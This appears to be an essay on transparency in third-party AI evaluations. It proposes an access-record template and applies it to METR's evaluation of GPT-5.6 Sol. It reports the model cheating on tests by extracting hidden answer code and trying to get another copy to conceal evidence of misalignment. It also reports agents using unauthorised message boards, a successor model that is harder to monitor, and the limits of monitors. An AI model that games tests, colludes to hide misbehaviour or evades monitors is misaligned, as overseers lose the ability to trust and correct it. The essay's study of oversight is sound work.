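For its review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR (2025) compared the redacted and unredacted versions. It found that Anthropic's publicly stated reasons justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version marked them accurately. After the GPT-5 evaluation, Sato listed three kinds of redacted material: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. A sceptical reader still has to trust METR's judgement, but knows that some of the traces are missing and can ask about them.

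METR did not have this freedom when it and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's monitoring in summer 2026. According to The Straits Times, they could not independently disclose redactions to the public summary. A reader of that summary can't tell whether OpenAI removed anything, or how important it was.

A redaction statement covers evidence that the evaluator saw but the reader can't. Evaluators also need to be able to describe evidence they never saw. This is sometimes called meta-transparency, which means being open about the conditions of an evaluation even when the evidence has to stay secret.

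Apollo Research negotiated several rights of this kind for its OpenAI pilot, including the right to report a refused attestation. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo's reports will also list the questions it could not assess, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo considers it essential that OpenAI allows it to explain the conditions and limits of its work.

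Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI, so Apollo will probably need these rights. Suppose OpenAI withheld the monitoring records for one month. Apollo could truthfully write that it found no attempted subversion in the records it examined, but that could mislead readers. With these rights, it could add that it couldn't assess that month.

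Infobae also points out that OpenAI can limit which supporting evidence Apollo publishes, which could make it hard for others to check how Apollo reached its conclusions. With meta-transparency, readers can see where the gaps are, but they still don't have the missing information.

### An access record

The template below is new and combines parts of these schemes. It is not a published standard, and no evaluator or developer has agreed to use it. It has separate entries for reading each channel and for changing it. It also separates development information that the evaluator inspected from information that the developer attested to.

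METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June 2026, is a good test of the template because METR was unusually open about its terms. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards. It also supplied a guide to setting up its coding agent, Codex, and updated its answers to METR's risk questionnaire. METR ran the model on its standard set of software tasks.

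In the table, "unknown" means that METR's public account doesn't settle the point. METR may well know the answer.

| Field | What to state | METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Name, checkpoint, and an identifier or hash | Final checkpoint and a railfree version. Identifier: unknown |
| Behaviour, read | Which outputs and past transcripts | Outputs from METR's own tests, through OpenAI's programming interface |
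| Behaviour, write | Control over prompts, tools and tool results | METR ran its own tasks. Control over the system prompt: unknown |
| Reasoning trace, read | Raw, summarised or none | Raw |
| Reasoning trace, write | Whether the evaluator could edit it and let the model continue | Unknown |
| Activations, read and write | Which layers, and whether steering was possible | Unknown, none listed |
| Weights, read and write | Gradients, copying, fine-tuning | Unknown, none listed |
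| Safeguards | On or off for each version | Usual safeguards off in the railfree version. Exact settings: unknown |
| Time | Dates and working days of access | Unknown |
| Compute and tools | Token budget, attempts per task, harness | Codex setup guide, and METR's own ReAct harness. Budget: unknown |
| Development information, inspected | Original records the evaluator read | Unknown, none listed |
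| Development information, attested | Statements the evaluator couldn't check | Questionnaire answers, accounts of internal incidents, some benchmark scores |
| Who could see the tests | Whether the developer could log or read them | Tests ran through OpenAI's interface. Whether OpenAI read them: unknown |
| Requests refused | What the evaluator asked for and didn't get, with reasons | Unknown |
| Publication rights | Who had to approve the report, and on what grounds | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve it |
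| Redactions | What the developer removed, and the effect | No change to conclusions or tone, according to METR. Facts removed: unknown |
| Payment | Fees, free access, free computing | No fee. Companies, including OpenAI, have provided access and tokens |
| Conflicts | Past, present and prospective ties | Some METR staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. Ties of the staff on this evaluation: unknown |

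Six of the 18 entries are entirely unknown, and seven more are partly unknown. Some of these gaps could have innocent explanations. For example, METR may never have asked for activations because it was testing software skills. But when a report lists only what a developer provided, readers can't tell whether a missing item was refused, unnecessary or not mentioned. Adding a line that says "not requested" where that was the case would make the reason clear.

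The entry for attested information is also uncertain. METR refers to incidents that OpenAI shared with it, but a reader can't tell whether OpenAI shared the original transcripts or only a written account. If METR read the transcripts, they belong in the row above. An evaluator filling in the record could easily specify which it received.

A standard non-disclosure agreement limited what METR could publish. METR could publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. They had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and not for unwelcome conclusions, and METR says it made no changes that it considered problematic. METR itself pointed out OpenAI's right to block conclusions, and warned the public against relying on the evaluation as robust formal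 oversight.

The payment entry is based on METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Recording only "unpaid" would leave out free access and tokens, which have value.

### Matching claims to access

The record is more useful when readers compare it with the claims people base on the evaluation. Apollo Research similarly proposes centring embedded evaluations on specific claims and reporting the assessments publicly. The next table shows common claims, the access each requires, and whether METR's evaluation could support it.

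| Claim | Access it requires | Could this evaluation support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this task | Behaviour, and a grader that recognises cheating | Yes |
| The model sometimes cheats on tests | Behaviour, with one confirmed case | Yes |
| The model lacks this capability | Safeguards off, a strong harness, a large budget and raw traces, preferably with fine-tuning | Partly |
| The model is not far ahead of other current models | The same tests and similar conditions for each model | Partly |
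| The safeguards withstand expert attackers | The safeguards as released, freedom to attack them, and a realistic budget | No, METR reports no such test |
| The model did not act covertly in internal use | Complete agent logs with raw traces, figures on monitoring coverage, and the right to search | No |
| Training did not reward deception | Training tasks, scores, transcripts of attempts, checkpoints, and records of how staff responded to warning signs | No |
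| Nobody trained the model to write nicer-looking reasoning | Every grader's inputs, and a log of changes to the training data | No, except on OpenAI's word |
| Customers get the model that METR tested | A hash, plus proof that the public product uses the same file | No |

The requirements for the claim about rewarding deception follow Apollo Research's proposal for assessing training runs. The middle column lists the minimum access for each claim. An evaluator with all of that access can still miss a flaw, so she should also estimate how likely she is to detect one if it exists.

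#### The claim about missing capabilities

METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, and it had much of the access needed to support a claim that a model lacks a capability. The railfree version let METR avoid mistaking refusals for inability, and the raw traces could help reveal sandbagging.

The main measurement, however, turned out to be unreliable. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating:

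- If cheating counted as failure, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it was about 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If cheating counted as success, it was more than 270 hours.

At 2,000 working hours a year, 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not treat any of the three figures as robust. It based its conclusion partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion seems reasonable, but some of the evidence for it came from OpenAI, which a reader could easily miss after learning that METR had tested the model without safeguards. OpenAI's playbook describes a similar problem in an earlier METR evaluation of GPT-5.4, in which human reviewers found cheating and the estimate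 fell from about 13 hours to about 6.

To solve this problem, METR needed harder tasks that are difficult to cheat on and a rule, chosen in advance, for scoring cheats. More access to the model would not have solved it. The access record therefore has to accompany a description of the method.

#### The claim about catching worse behaviour

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed things fairly openly, and OpenAI noticed this and told METR. METR took some reassurance from this too, inferring that OpenAI would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking.

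According to the record, the evidence for this inference includes OpenAI's own account of what its monitors found. The monitors caught obvious misbehaviour, which suggests that they work, but a model that hides its misbehaviour well could get past them. METR acknowledges this, and noted that some incidents involved attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. It wrote that it could become more worried if future models misbehave less visibly, because they may have learned to avoid detection. It added that settling the question requires deep access to the developer's internal systems and can't be done with an ordinary evaluation before release.

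GPT-6 Astra soon fitted this pattern. It had fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, and its reasoning was harder to monitor. If the record showed that an evaluator had access only to behaviour and the reasoning trace, readers would know that the evaluator probably couldn't tell whether Astra was better behaved or better at hiding misbehaviour.

METR's claims about GPT-5.6 Sol mostly stay within what its access can support, but other people may drop the qualifications when they shorten those claims. If a company announced that independent evaluators had found no sign of its model working against it, a journalist with a record of the evaluators' access could check whether they had seen any logs of internal use. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the journalist could also point out that Apollo Research's reassuring finding on scheming only compared the model with recent OpenAI models and pre-release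 checkpoints, so the finding would still hold if all of them posed the same serious risk.

### What the record can't reveal

A list of the requests a developer refused leaves out anything the evaluator didn't know to request. For example, METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in late June, doesn't mention the unauthorised message boards that OpenAI's agents had been using during training since May. If METR didn't know about the boards, it couldn't have asked for the messages. The entry for refused requests could then have truthfully read "none", which would probably have reassured readers.

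One remedy is for the developer to list the relevant records, such as every training run, monitoring system and incident log, before the evaluator decides what to request. This list would itself be an attestation, and it couldn't include problems the developer hasn't noticed. But later evidence could disprove a specific statement like "we have no other incident logs", so the developer would have reason to check before making it.

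Evaluators can also test whether a list is complete by comparing it with another. Suppose the security team recorded 40 incidents, the team that monitors AI agents recorded 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The monitoring team therefore caught half of the security team's incidents. If it caught half of all incidents, there were about 60. In general, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ incidents on the two lists and $m$ on both, the estimated total is

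$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

The two lists contain 50 different incidents, so about 10 are probably missing from both. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Incidents that are hard to notice will tend to be missing from both lists, so the true total could be much higher, especially if an agent was trying to hide them. Teams that share information will have similar lists, which would also make the estimate too low.

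Someone also has to check the record. Evaluators know more about their access than anyone else outside the developer, but they may not want to draw attention to how limited it was. Developers have a similar incentive. The evaluator and the developer could fill in the record separately and publish any disagreements. As a security measure, Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers log who connects to their servers and which files they open. The same logs could show whether an evaluator inspected a file and for how many days.

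People without special access can do part of the checking. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. Outsiders could examine access records in the same way, and a public comparison might embarrass companies whose entries were mostly blank. But they would find missing entries more easily than false ones. If a record listed the raw trace when the evaluator had read a summary instead, nobody could discover this from the record alone.

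Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent analysis of the quality of audits, with the results made public. They also warn that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". The same could happen to an access record, because a developer could offer a few minutes with each channel to get a "yes" in every row. The template therefore has fields for dates, budgets and details. Charnock and colleagues note that extra information is less useful to an evaluator who has no time to use it, so readers who see a long list of documents should also check how many days the evaluator had.

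Governments could help by agreeing on a common format. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US, aims to build internationally recognised ways of evaluating advanced AI. In its best practice document, the network describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption (NAAIMES, 2026). If its members used the same format, readers could compare the access that different developers allow, and a developer would find it harder to leave out an entry that its competitors had filled in.

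Developers could fairly object that some entries would reveal secrets. A hypothetical entry such as "OpenAI declined to share the file on the 12 June incident" would reveal to the public that an incident happened on 12 June. The public record could instead show that OpenAI withheld one incident file for security reasons. Brundage and colleagues already suggest publishing redacted audit reports while company boards, and sometimes regulators, receive the full versions. An access record could work the same way, as long as the public version included the number of requests the developer refused and the kind of evidence each one concerned.
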